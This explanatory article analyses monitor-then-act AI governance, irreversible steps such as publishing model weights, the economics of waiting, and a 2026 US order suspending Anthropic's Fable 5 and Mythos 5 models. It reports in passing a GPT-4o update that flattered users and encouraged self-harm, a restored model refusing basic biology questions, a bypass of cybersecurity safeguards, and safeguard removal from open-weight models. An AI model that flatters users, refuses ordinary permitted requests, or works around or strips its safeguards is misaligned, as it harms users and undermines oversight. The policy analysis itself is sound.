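# Monitor-then-act AI governance and steps that cannot be undone

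## What monitor-then-act governance is and which steps cannot be undone

Under a monitor-then-act policy, a government or company allows an activity, watches for a stated sign of danger, and intervenes when the sign appears. In artificial intelligence, the activity is usually developing or releasing a model, a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, code or other output. The sign might be a test in which the model gives real help with a cyberattack, and the intervention might be a delay, a security requirement or a ban. Supporters like the approach because it avoids restricting harmless models. Its weakness is that the intervention may come too late to prevent the harm.

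In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, recommended monitor-then-act governance for powerful AI models that anyone can download. President Biden had ordered the agency to study these models. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compared three courses: restrict the models, evaluate them continuously and keep the capacity to respond, or accept and promote openness. NTIA chose the second. It advised against restrictions "at this time" and asked the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on the evaluations. NTIA's fact sheet on the report mentions limits on the availability of models "if warranted", but most of the difficulty is in deciding whether they are warranted.

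Under licensing, by contrast, the developer must show that a system is safe before going ahead. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, compare this with the US Food and Drug Administration's regime and reject it for AI because governments have a poor record of predicting where a technology will go. They also reject "permissionless innovation", the view that government should enforce existing laws, help industry write voluntary standards, and otherwise stay out. They propose a well-prepared form of monitor-then-act, in which governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend freely on reporting rules, testing and expert staff, so that they can regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Winter and Bullock concede that this capacity takes years to build, and that a government that starts only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late.

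In practice, licensing and monitor-then-act differ in whether an activity can proceed before anyone knows if it is dangerous. Licensing holds the activity back, so a slow investigation delays the developer and any benefits the product would bring the public. Monitor-then-act lets the activity continue, which leaves the public exposed to possible harm for as long as the investigation takes. Whether that exposure is acceptable depends on how much of the harm a late intervention can still repair.

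### The dilemma behind the policy

The case for waiting is that early evidence is poor. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

The problem is older than AI. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described what scholars now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in its life a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Later the harms are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge had little faith in better prediction. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open and to prefer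 choices that they could correct after finding a mistake. Monitor-then-act provides for finding the mistake but assumes that correction will still be possible.

Legal scholars discuss a related difficulty, the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the law and ethics that should guide it. According to the introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a regulation then often fits only an earlier version of the technology.

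*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that forty years of experience refute the bleakest reading of Collingridge. Industrial countries began to clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, yet the controls did catch up. But the article counts late control as a success only where nature can tolerate the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible change. That condition may not hold for some steps in AI.

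### Weights and who holds them

An AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets the weights, which hold what the model has learned. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison.

Users can reach a hosted model only through servers its developer controls, either on a web page or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The developer can see the requests, refuse some of them, close an account, repair a fault for every user at once, or switch the model off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*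 (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these releases leave out the training data and the training process. The framework matters partly because the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote it with Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes weights.

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can use to one whose weights, data and code are free for any purpose. For a policy that may need to withdraw access, the important boundary is between the fourth and fifth levels. At the fourth, customers can train the model further for their own needs, but only through the developer's API, whereas at the fifth they can download the weights. According to NTIA's *Background*, releasing the weights has three consequences. Users can alter the model beyond what the developer intended, and some will remove its safeguards. The developer can no longer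 control or see how the model is used. Users can also run the model on their own machines, which protects their private data and also hides misuse.

### Three steps that may be irreversible

An irreversible step is an event whose effects no later order can remove. AI policy has at least three candidates.

The clearest example of a step that cannot be undone is publishing a model's weights. Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can publish the weights of a closed model at any time but cannot take them back once others have copies. Many standard safety procedures assume that the developer can restrict access or roll back a release, so they stop working once the weights are published. Theft of the weights has much the same effect. Winter and Bullock note that a laboratory with secure weights can delay deployment after an alarming test result, but loses this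 option if an adversary already has a copy.

A second step that may be irreversible is the spread of a capability to other developers. Once several companies have trained models with the same dangerous ability, an order to the first company no longer controls it, even if that company obeys at once. The diffusion lag is the time between the first model with a capability and the first open-weight model that matches it. Bengio and colleagues put the general gap between leading closed and open-weight models at less than a year.

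The spread of an ability also changes what a restriction can achieve. NTIA judged open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what closed models, earlier releases and other technologies already pose. By this measure, each new release looks less dangerous as the ability becomes more common. This reasoning is sound for any single release, but it can mislead when applied repeatedly because small additions accumulate, as both Bengio and colleagues and Tse and colleagues warn. A regulator could approve every release in a series and end up with a total risk it would have refused at the start.

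The third candidate is deploying a model that many people come to depend on. This is Collingridge's late stage, when the developer of a hosted model can still withdraw it, but doing so is expensive and politically hard. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and how groups with an interest in its survival form and resist control.

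Irreversibility therefore comes in degrees, even for published weights. Bengio and colleagues observe that platforms where developers share code and models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can take a model down. This makes it much harder for casual misusers to get, although a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere. NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which can be served with legal demands. Tse and colleagues add that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill, so these models are mainly a danger in the hands of well-resourced groups. But one such group can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version for others to use.

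The value of these partial remedies depends on the harm. A takedown that keeps a model from ninety-nine of every hundred people who would misuse it would be very effective against fraud, where the damage grows with the number of fraudsters. But it may achieve very little against a weapon that a single competent group could build.

### The timeline and the lead-time condition

The response time of a monitor-then-act policy is the sum of three intervals: from when a capability comes into existence to when the decision-maker learns of it, from then to a binding decision, and from that decision to when it takes effect. The warning lead time runs from when the capability comes into existence to the irreversible step. The figures in this table are invented.

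| Interval | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation latency | The capability exists | The decision-maker knows of it | 60 days |
| Decision latency | The decision-maker knows | A binding decision | 90 days |
| Effect latency | A binding decision | The decision takes effect | 10 days |
| Response time | The capability exists | The decision takes effect | 160 days |
| Warning lead time | The capability exists | The irreversible step | 120 days |

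The policy works only if

warning lead time ≥ evaluation latency + decision latency + effect latency.

In the example, monitor-then-act governance fails because the officials' order takes effect forty days after the weights are published, even though they learned of the danger two months before publication.

Because the three latencies add, saving a day on any of them shortens the total delay by a day. But if the developer publishes on day 45, before anyone knows of the capability, even an instant decision with instant effect comes too late, and only faster evaluation could have helped. NTIA recognized this possibility in its own recommendation, writing that most research examines models that have already been released, so the evidence that would justify restricting weights "might arise only after" the release of the models concerned.

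The time available to respond to a capability starts running when the capability exists, which may be well before anyone demonstrates it. Evaluators have to draw an ability out of a model with prompts, tools and further training, a process called elicitation, and an ability can go unnoticed until somebody finds the right method. Winter and Bullock likewise point out that developers may at first be unaware of what their own systems can do.

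This way of dividing up delay comes from economics. *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (Friedman, 1948) splits the lag in government responses to booms and slumps into the time from need to recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to effect. Friedman used the division to argue for automatic responses, such as tax receipts that fall by themselves in a recession, over measures that officials must choose each time. He wrote that deciding in advance what to do in each case removes the delay in choosing a tax change, but the authorities must still inform taxpayers and print new forms. Similarly, an if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, then protections Y must be in place", can shorten the decision, but someone still has to run the test and build the protections.

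Friedman also saw that the first lag could be negative if officials could forecast the need for action, though he thought forecasters' record was a reason not to rely on this. The comparison with AI governance fails because late action has different consequences in the two cases. A late tax cut may make the next boom worse, but the government can then raise taxes again. Once a model's weights have been published, an order against publishing them accomplishes almost nothing, and no later order can make up for the delay.

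### Whose step it is

Whether the date of the irreversible step is fixed, as we have assumed so far, depends on who takes the step.

When the party under the policy controls the step, it can postpone it. For example, Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI first let selected security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then offered wider access and an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Opening a model to a few vetted users and widening the circle later is known as staged access. A developer that holds its weights until the evaluators and decision-makers have finished automatically meets the lead-time condition, however slow they are. In the example above, it would publish on day 160 or later instead of day 120, a delay of at least forty days. Such a hold is in effect a limited form of licensing within a monitor-then-act policy, and monitoring alone does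 not secure it. Someone must have the authority to impose the hold, or the developer must have promised it, before the sign of danger appears.

When a rival outside the policy's reach controls the step, the government cannot change its date. The rival may be a foreign company, a domestic one that never signed a voluntary commitment, or a thief. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model of a kind that another company considers too dangerous to release. The government can shorten its own response time in such cases, but it cannot lengthen the lead time. Chinese regulators can postpone a release of weights by Z.AI, for example, while for an agency in Washington the date of the same release is closer to fixed.

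A rival's release also limits how long a developer can delay wide access to a capability by withholding its own model. Suppose a developer could publish a model on day 120 and a rival will publish an equally capable one on day 200. If the developer holds back indefinitely, the public gains 80 days. Those days are valuable if people use them to prepare. For example, software companies can repair the flaws that the model can find, and firms that make DNA to order can start screening for dangerous sequences. The adaptation buffer is the period between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. If evaluators first demonstrate the capability on day 60, the developer's restraint lengthens the buffer from 60 days to 140.

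## When waiting for evidence is worth it and when it is not

A developer that holds back a model gives people time to prepare, but it also withholds any benefits the model would have brought them. Economists have studied this kind of trade-off since the 1970s, starting with forests. A government that keeps a forest this year can still clear it for farmland next year. If it clears the forest now, it gets the crops sooner, but it cannot bring the old forest back if biologists later find something valuable there.

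*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can lower the net benefit of an activity, so an efficient policy will generally restrict it somewhat. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examined a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages take irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome. They overlook the chance to learn before committing. Economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value.

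### A worked example

Suppose that releasing a model yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. With probability p the model is dangerous, and then it also does damage of 150 in the second period. Nobody can recall the model once it is released. If the regulator waits one period, it learns whether the model is dangerous and releases the model only if it is safe.

Releasing now is worth 20 − 150p on average. Waiting gives up the first 10 and collects the second only if the model is safe, so it is worth 10(1 − p).

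| Probability of danger | Release now | Wait one period | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5 | 9.5 | Release |
| 7.1% | 9.3 | 9.3 | Equal |
| 10% | 5 | 9 | Wait |
| 13.3% | 0 | 8.7 | Wait |
| 20% | −10 | 8 | Wait |

At a 10% risk, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis approves the release because releasing immediately is worth 5 and never releasing is worth 0. It leaves out the option of waiting, which is worth 9. Most studies proceed this way, according to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis. Once the regulator counts waiting as a choice, the highest risk at which it should release immediately falls from 13.3% to 7.1%.

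Waiting gives up the first period's benefit of 10, but it avoids a net loss of 140 (the damage of 150 less the second period's benefit) if the model is dangerous. At a 10% chance of danger, the avoided loss averages 14, so waiting is better by 4 on average. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) stated the same rule for companies, which should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information they would gain.

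Economists measure quasi-option value in two ways. The OECD uses the gain over the best choice that involves no waiting, which here is 9 − 5 = 4. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) treats it as a notional tax on the irreversible choice, large enough to correct a decision-maker who overlooks the chance to learn. That person would value holding off at 0, because releasing in the second period without new evidence loses 5 on average. With learning, holding off is worth 9, so the tax is 9. The tax lowers the value of immediate release from 5 to −4, which is below 0, so the person correctly waits.

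An irreversible action can still be the right one, as Arrow and Fisher themselves warned in a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote. At a 5% risk, for example, the regulator should release at once. Quasi-option value may also be small compared with other uncertainties. The OECD reports that Bulte and colleagues estimated it for forests in Costa Rica in 2002 and found that it mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

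For AI, the usual question is how bad the damage could be, and the answer greatly changes how high the risk must be for waiting to be worth it. If the damage in the example were 1,500 instead of 150, waiting would be the better choice at any risk above about 0.7%.

### If the release can be withdrawn

Now suppose that the developer hosts the model and can withdraw it at the end of the first period, before any damage occurs. As before, the regulator learns the truth at that point. Releasing now yields 10 in the first period and another 10 in the second if the model is safe, for an expected total of 20 − 10p. This is 10 more than waiting, whatever the risk. Releasing now yields 19 rather than 9 at a 10% risk, and 15 rather than 5 at a 50% risk.

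When withdrawal works, holding a product back for study only loses the benefits it would have brought in the meantime. Monitor-then-act governance works best in this situation, which covers a great deal of ordinary software. But the lead-time condition still applies, so the withdrawal has to take effect before the damage begins. If it doesn't, the regulator is back in the first version of the example.

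Many withdrawals prevent only part of the damage. At a 10% risk and damage of 150, immediate release still beats waiting if withdrawal would prevent more than a third of the damage. With damage of 1,500, withdrawal would have to prevent more than 93%. The case for relying on partial remedies such as takedowns therefore weakens as the possible damage grows.

### Whether waiting teaches anything

The example also assumes that one period of waiting reveals the truth. If waiting reveals nothing, the regulator faces the same gamble one period later, with half the benefits lost. The OECD makes the general point that waiting gains nothing when further information cannot resolve the ignorance.

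Real tests fall between these extremes, so the value of a pause depends on how well the testing done during it detects dangerous models. Suppose that testing catches a dangerous model with probability λ and never flags a safe one. If the regulator releases any model that passes, waiting is worth 9 − 14(1 − λ) at a 10% risk. This exceeds the 5 from immediate release only if λ is above about 71%. If λ is below about 36%, a pass is such weak evidence that the regulator should not release the model even if it passes.

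How evidence arises matters as much as how good it is. The economist A. Myrick Freeman had pointed out that developing a site is sometimes the only way to find out what it is worth. In reply, Fisher and Hanemann distinguished "dependent learning", in which the irreversible step itself produces the information, from "independent learning", in which the information arrives whether or not anyone takes that step. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to learn whether a field off the California coast is worth exploiting, whereas biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but thought independent learning was more common when the uncertainty is about environmental harm.

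The same disagreement returned when economists began to model AI.

#### Slow adoption when learning comes with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose many sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some sectors already using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage they do is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

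In this model, society learns about the risk only as time passes. If a disaster is coming, it has the same chance of arriving each year, however many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without one makes society a little more confident that none is coming. The best policy is to begin with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and extend use as confidence grows. Adoption usually starts slowly and then accelerates.

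Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which the initial probability of disaster is 20% and a disaster, if one is coming, would take 20 years on average to arrive. The damage would be one to five times a sector's output, and a sector using the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming has fallen only to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one grows at 3.8%.

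The model's most surprising result is that a better technology should spread more slowly. A more capable technology would do more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also gives the distant future more weight, so a short delay at the beginning sacrifices relatively little. The result holds only when a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth. When the damage is small, faster growth means the technology should be adopted faster.

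The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how little anyone knows about the right values. The figures also depend on society learning very slowly, by waiting for bad news with no test that could reveal it sooner. A laboratory test that settled the matter in a year would remove most of the reason for such a long delay. The more durable finding is that a company that bears only part of the damage adopts too early, so even a well-informed market would move faster than is best for society.

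#### Faster adoption when learning comes from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that time alone brings knowledge, which Gans calls "lab learning" and contrasts with learning by doing. In Gans's two-period model, the chance of discovering a real harm equals the share of possible uses in which people have adopted AI, so nobody learns anything if AI goes unused, and a harm is certain to be discovered by the end of the first period if adoption is complete.

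Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 50 per period, and that the future counts as much as the present. A regulator who could never learn would adopt AI fully if the probability of harm were below 20%, and otherwise not at all. If the regulator can learn from use and reverse the adoption, the limit rises to 33%. Between 20% and 33%, the expected damage in the first period exceeds the benefit, but adoption is still worthwhile because the regulator learns whether to continue.

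When adoption cannot be reversed, the same regulator is more careful. It still adopts fully at a 10% probability of harm. At 20%, its best choice is to adopt halfway, which gives it an even chance of discovering a harm while keeping half of the economy uncommitted. Above roughly 23%, it does not adopt at all. Gans calls a regulator optimistic if it expects, before learning anything, that the benefits will exceed the damage. The table shows the effect on first-period adoption, compared with a regulator who cannot learn.

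| | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for some pessimists |
| Learning in the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman less than their conclusions suggest. Both papers give a reason for caution when a step cannot be undone and the regulator would otherwise have taken it. They disagree about where the evidence comes from, which depends on the harm. Gans expects laboratory testing to work for things that behave much the same in the world as in the laboratory, such as medicines and building materials. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the thing tested. For example, a laboratory test could not show whether students with AI tutors will learn more or less over several years.

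The dangers of published weights that worry people most, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, look closer to the first kind. Evaluators can test for these abilities before the developer publishes the weights. They may miss some, and NTIA was right that much of the research so far has examined models already released. Still, a developer rarely has to publish the weights to learn whether its model can write working attack code.

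Halfway adoption also makes little sense for model weights. A regulator can let AI into half the schools in a country, but a developer cannot in practice publish a file to only half the world. It can instead offer staged access on its own servers and learn from how the model is used without taking the irreversible step of publishing the weights.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model such trials in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator first either permits a release or requires a trial with a limited number of users, and then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. The first users provide the most information. In one version of their formula, a trial with a quarter of the users needed for certainty has an even chance of producing useful information. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and that the regulator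 cannot observe their beliefs. A tax on expected harm then fails because the regulator does not know how strongly each developer will react to it, but the two-stage rule works whatever developers believe. They note that critics used to find it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about the risks. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model.

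A trial leaves some uncertainty because, as Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge, short-run effects may differ from later ones. The trial also has to be reversible. If someone steals the model's weights while it is running, the regulator has accidentally taken the irreversible step.

### Delaying the law and delaying the release

Opponents of early regulation use the same economics to reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, starts from the idea of a real option, which is a company's right, but not obligation, to make an investment later when it knows more. Rinehart argues that regulators hold a similar option, and that if they legislate now, they give up the chance to write a better law once the problems are clear. On this view, waiting is often the best response when technology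 is developing faster than the law. Some rules already apply in the meantime. Rinehart counts more than 500 AI-related regulations, standards and other documents at the US federal level, in addition to consumer protection law and powers to recall products.

The argument for waiting is strong when applied to laws. Companies cannot recover the money they spend complying with a law if the legislature later changes or repeals it. Officials build careers around the rules, and firms build products around them. A law written for one generation of models may fit the next one badly, and Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that early action can entrench measures that do not work.

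But the regulator in the worked example waits by delaying the release, while Rinehart's legislators wait by delaying the law. Unless something else restrains the developer, the release then goes ahead in the meantime, and at a 10% risk society gets the 5 from releasing now instead of the 9 from learning first. An option is also worth holding only until it expires. A legislature can wait years to regulate an unfair hiring program and still stop its use when the law takes effect, but its option to prevent the publication of a particular set of weights expires once they are published.

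Rinehart adds that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. That would be right if a government could still act on what it detected, but the power to recall products does not let it remove copies of a file from thousands of private machines.

The real-options argument can even favour some early legislation. A statute that lets an agency delay a release for a limited time, if a test gives cause, preserves the opportunity to decide later whether a model is too dangerous. A detailed code for how companies must build their models is much closer to the premature commitment that Rinehart fears.

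The worked example was too favorable to the regulator because it assumed that a hold would end as soon as the model proved safe. Suppose that with probability r the hold becomes permanent, perhaps because no official wants the blame for lifting it. Waiting is then worth 10(1 − p)(1 − r). At a 10% risk that is 9(1 − r), which is more than the 5 from immediate release only if r is below 44%. Someone who believes that temporary restrictions usually become permanent can therefore accept every other number in the example and still prefer to release. If the damage were 1,500, however, immediate release would lose 130 on average, and even a hold certain to become permanent would be better.

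Irreversibility can therefore be a reason to act as well as a reason to wait, as economists found with climate policy. The OECD describes both unrecoverable spending on emissions cuts and irreversible warming; delay avoids the first and adds to the second. In a Harvard Kennedy School analysis of AI regulation, Gibson and Tang similarly treat a regulation as an investment that the government can delay, expand, revise or abandon. They recommend reopening decisions as evidence comes in, but also erring on the side of caution because the harm could be close to existential. The two recommendations are compatible if the government can actually lift the cautious measure.

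### When the test result should not change the decision

A regulator that waits for a test result plans to act differently depending on whether the result is good or bad. Sometimes one kind of mistake is so much worse than the other that no likely result should change the decision. Signal detection theory, a statistical method for making decisions from unreliable evidence, describes when this happens.

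Suppose that a test gives each model a danger score. Safe models score 0 on average and dangerous ones score d, and in both groups the scores vary around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The larger d is, the better the test separates the groups. The regulator stops every model that scores above a cutoff. A false alarm stops a safe model, and a miss lets a dangerous one through. The cutoff that minimises the average cost of mistakes is

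cutoff = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(cost of a false alarm × probability of safety) ÷ (cost of a miss × probability of danger)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the table, one model in ten is dangerous and a false alarm costs 10. The middle case uses the net loss of 140 from the worked example.

| Cost of a miss | Separation (d) | Best cutoff | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
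| 0.14 | 1 | 7.0 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 140 | 1 | 0.1 | 48% | 83% |
| 140,000 | 1 | −6.8 | Almost all | Almost all |
| 140,000 | 4 | 0.2 | 44% | 99.99% |

When the loss from a miss is 0.14, the regulator should let every model through without waiting for the test. When the loss is 140,000 and the test is weak, the regulator should stop every model without waiting. Waiting and monitoring makes sense only between these extremes, and a better test widens that range. With a separation of 4, the test is useful even when a miss would be catastrophic, and more than half of the safe models can go ahead.

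If a test is very poor and one mistake is even slightly worse than the other, there is no point in waiting for the result before deciding. This may explain some of the polarisation over AI. If two people both distrust the tests and disagree only about which mistake is worse, one will demand an immediate ban and the other an immediate end to all restrictions, and neither will have any reason to support monitoring.

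The method needs estimates of the losses from a miss and from a false alarm, which are much easier to make for a program that reads X-rays than for a general-purpose model whose uses nobody can list in advance. The loss from a false alarm also depends on what the regulator does to the models it stops. A permanent ban on a safe model destroys all of its benefits, while a short hold only delays them. Suppose the regulator imposes a hold just long enough for a conclusive second test, and the loss from wrongly holding a safe model is 1 instead of 10. With a loss of 140 from a miss and the weak first test, the best cutoff falls from 0.1 to −2.2. The regulator should then hold about 99% of safe models and nearly all dangerous ones, on evidence far too weak to justify banning any of them.

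## Withdrawing a hosted model, released weights and a widely used product

In the earlier timeline, an order took ten days to come into force. That figure was invented, and the real one depends heavily on how the developer released the model. A US government order in June 2026 provided an unusually exact measurement for a hosted model.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter required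 the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, even its own foreign employees in the United States. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported on his weblog that he still had access at 9:01pm. He ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and received the last reply just before 9:58pm and the first error message at 9:59pm. The effect latency for his account was about 4 hours and 38 minutes. Other customers may have lost access somewhat earlier or later.

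The speed was partly due to the legal instrument. Commerce can use an "is-informed" letter to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for a particular activity, with no public rule or consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes these letters as fairly routine for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

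The rest came from Anthropic's decision to comply first and argue afterwards. It had grounds to challenge the order. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If Anthropic had gone to court before complying and a judge had suspended the order, the effect latency could have been weeks. A government can therefore expect a latency of under five hours if the company cooperates.

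#### What the order could not undo

Fable 5 had been available for a little over three days when Anthropic shut it down. Even instant compliance would have shortened that period by only about a twentieth. Users kept whatever they had obtained from the model, including any software flaws it had found for them. Anyone who had learned the bypass still knew it and could try it on other models. Users could also have saved the model's answers and trained another model on them, a technique called distillation.

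Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). These records could help Anthropic identify an attacker and warn the victims, but they could not take back the help the attacker had received.

#### Anthropic's objection

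Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. It objected that the letter gave no details of the danger, and that a narrow way around the safeguards was no reason to recall a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases of leading models.

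It also argued that the recall took nothing away from attackers. In Anthropic's tests, many weaker models found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model tested could do the same, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, likewise concluded that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere.

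Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, which concerns only what the Amazon researchers had found. A bypass that exposes a minor ability may be an early sign that somebody will find a more serious bypass, and Anthropic itself said that the underlying model could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its product was.

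Evidence too weak to support a ban can still justify a short hold, so the weakness of the evidence alone does not show that Commerce was wrong to act. The stronger objection is that the order was too broad. It was aimed at foreigners but also cut off every American customer, including organisations using Mythos 5 to defend critical infrastructure.

#### How access came back

On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of about 18 days. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

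Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. However, it also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Some users also complained that the model now refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

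The suspension would have been far more disruptive if Anthropic had offered no other model. Willison's test ended with an error message and an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model that the order did not cover. Blocked requests to the restored Fable 5 also go to Opus 4.8. A fallback like this lets a developer withdraw a dangerous model without cutting customers off entirely.

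### Released weights

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

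Three million downloads a month is about 100,000 a day. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights and people had downloaded them at that rate, there would have been some 300,000 downloads before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, and another 19,000 or so before the weights were taken down, assuming that took as long as Anthropic's shutdown of the model. Many downloads are repeats or automatic, so fewer people than that would have a copy, but any of them could make more.

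#### Why the usual controls stop working

A downloaded copy of the weights runs without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot shut it off. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. No central server holds the file, so a government cannot get it removed by ordering a single operator to take it down.

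Open-weight models are also harder to withdraw because developers modify and republish them, often in other countries and several times over. For instance, an article in Lawfare reported that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, two days after the Fable order. Anyone trying to take down an original model would also have to find the versions derived from it.

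Monitoring and user bans stop working too, because someone running a downloaded model sends no requests to its developer and has no account to close. The developer can write a licence that forbids harmful uses, but NTIA notes that such terms can be hard to enforce. The developer can also publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it.

Safeguards are also easy to remove. Filters that check requests and answers are separate programs, so a user can leave them out. Refusals trained into the weights are somewhat more durable, but further training can remove them. Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of text models altered to remove refusals. They conclude that defences against tampering can at best make removal laborious, which is the aim of research into safeguards that survive release.

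#### Takedowns by hosting sites

A government or a developer can still ask sites such as Hugging Face to remove a model. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that a US ban would apply to these sites and the large American cloud companies, and that ordinary businesses would then avoid the model as they avoid other illegal goods. MacCarthy compares this with gun laws, which governments enforce even though some criminals evade them.

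The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, takes the opposite view. He says people share published weights around the world "in minutes", so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans while bad actors abroad downloaded the files anyway. MacCarthy replies that such people would still need a platform like Hugging Face or a cloud company's servers. This goes too far, because BitTorrent is another source, and someone who already has the file and suitable machines needs neither the platform nor the cloud servers.

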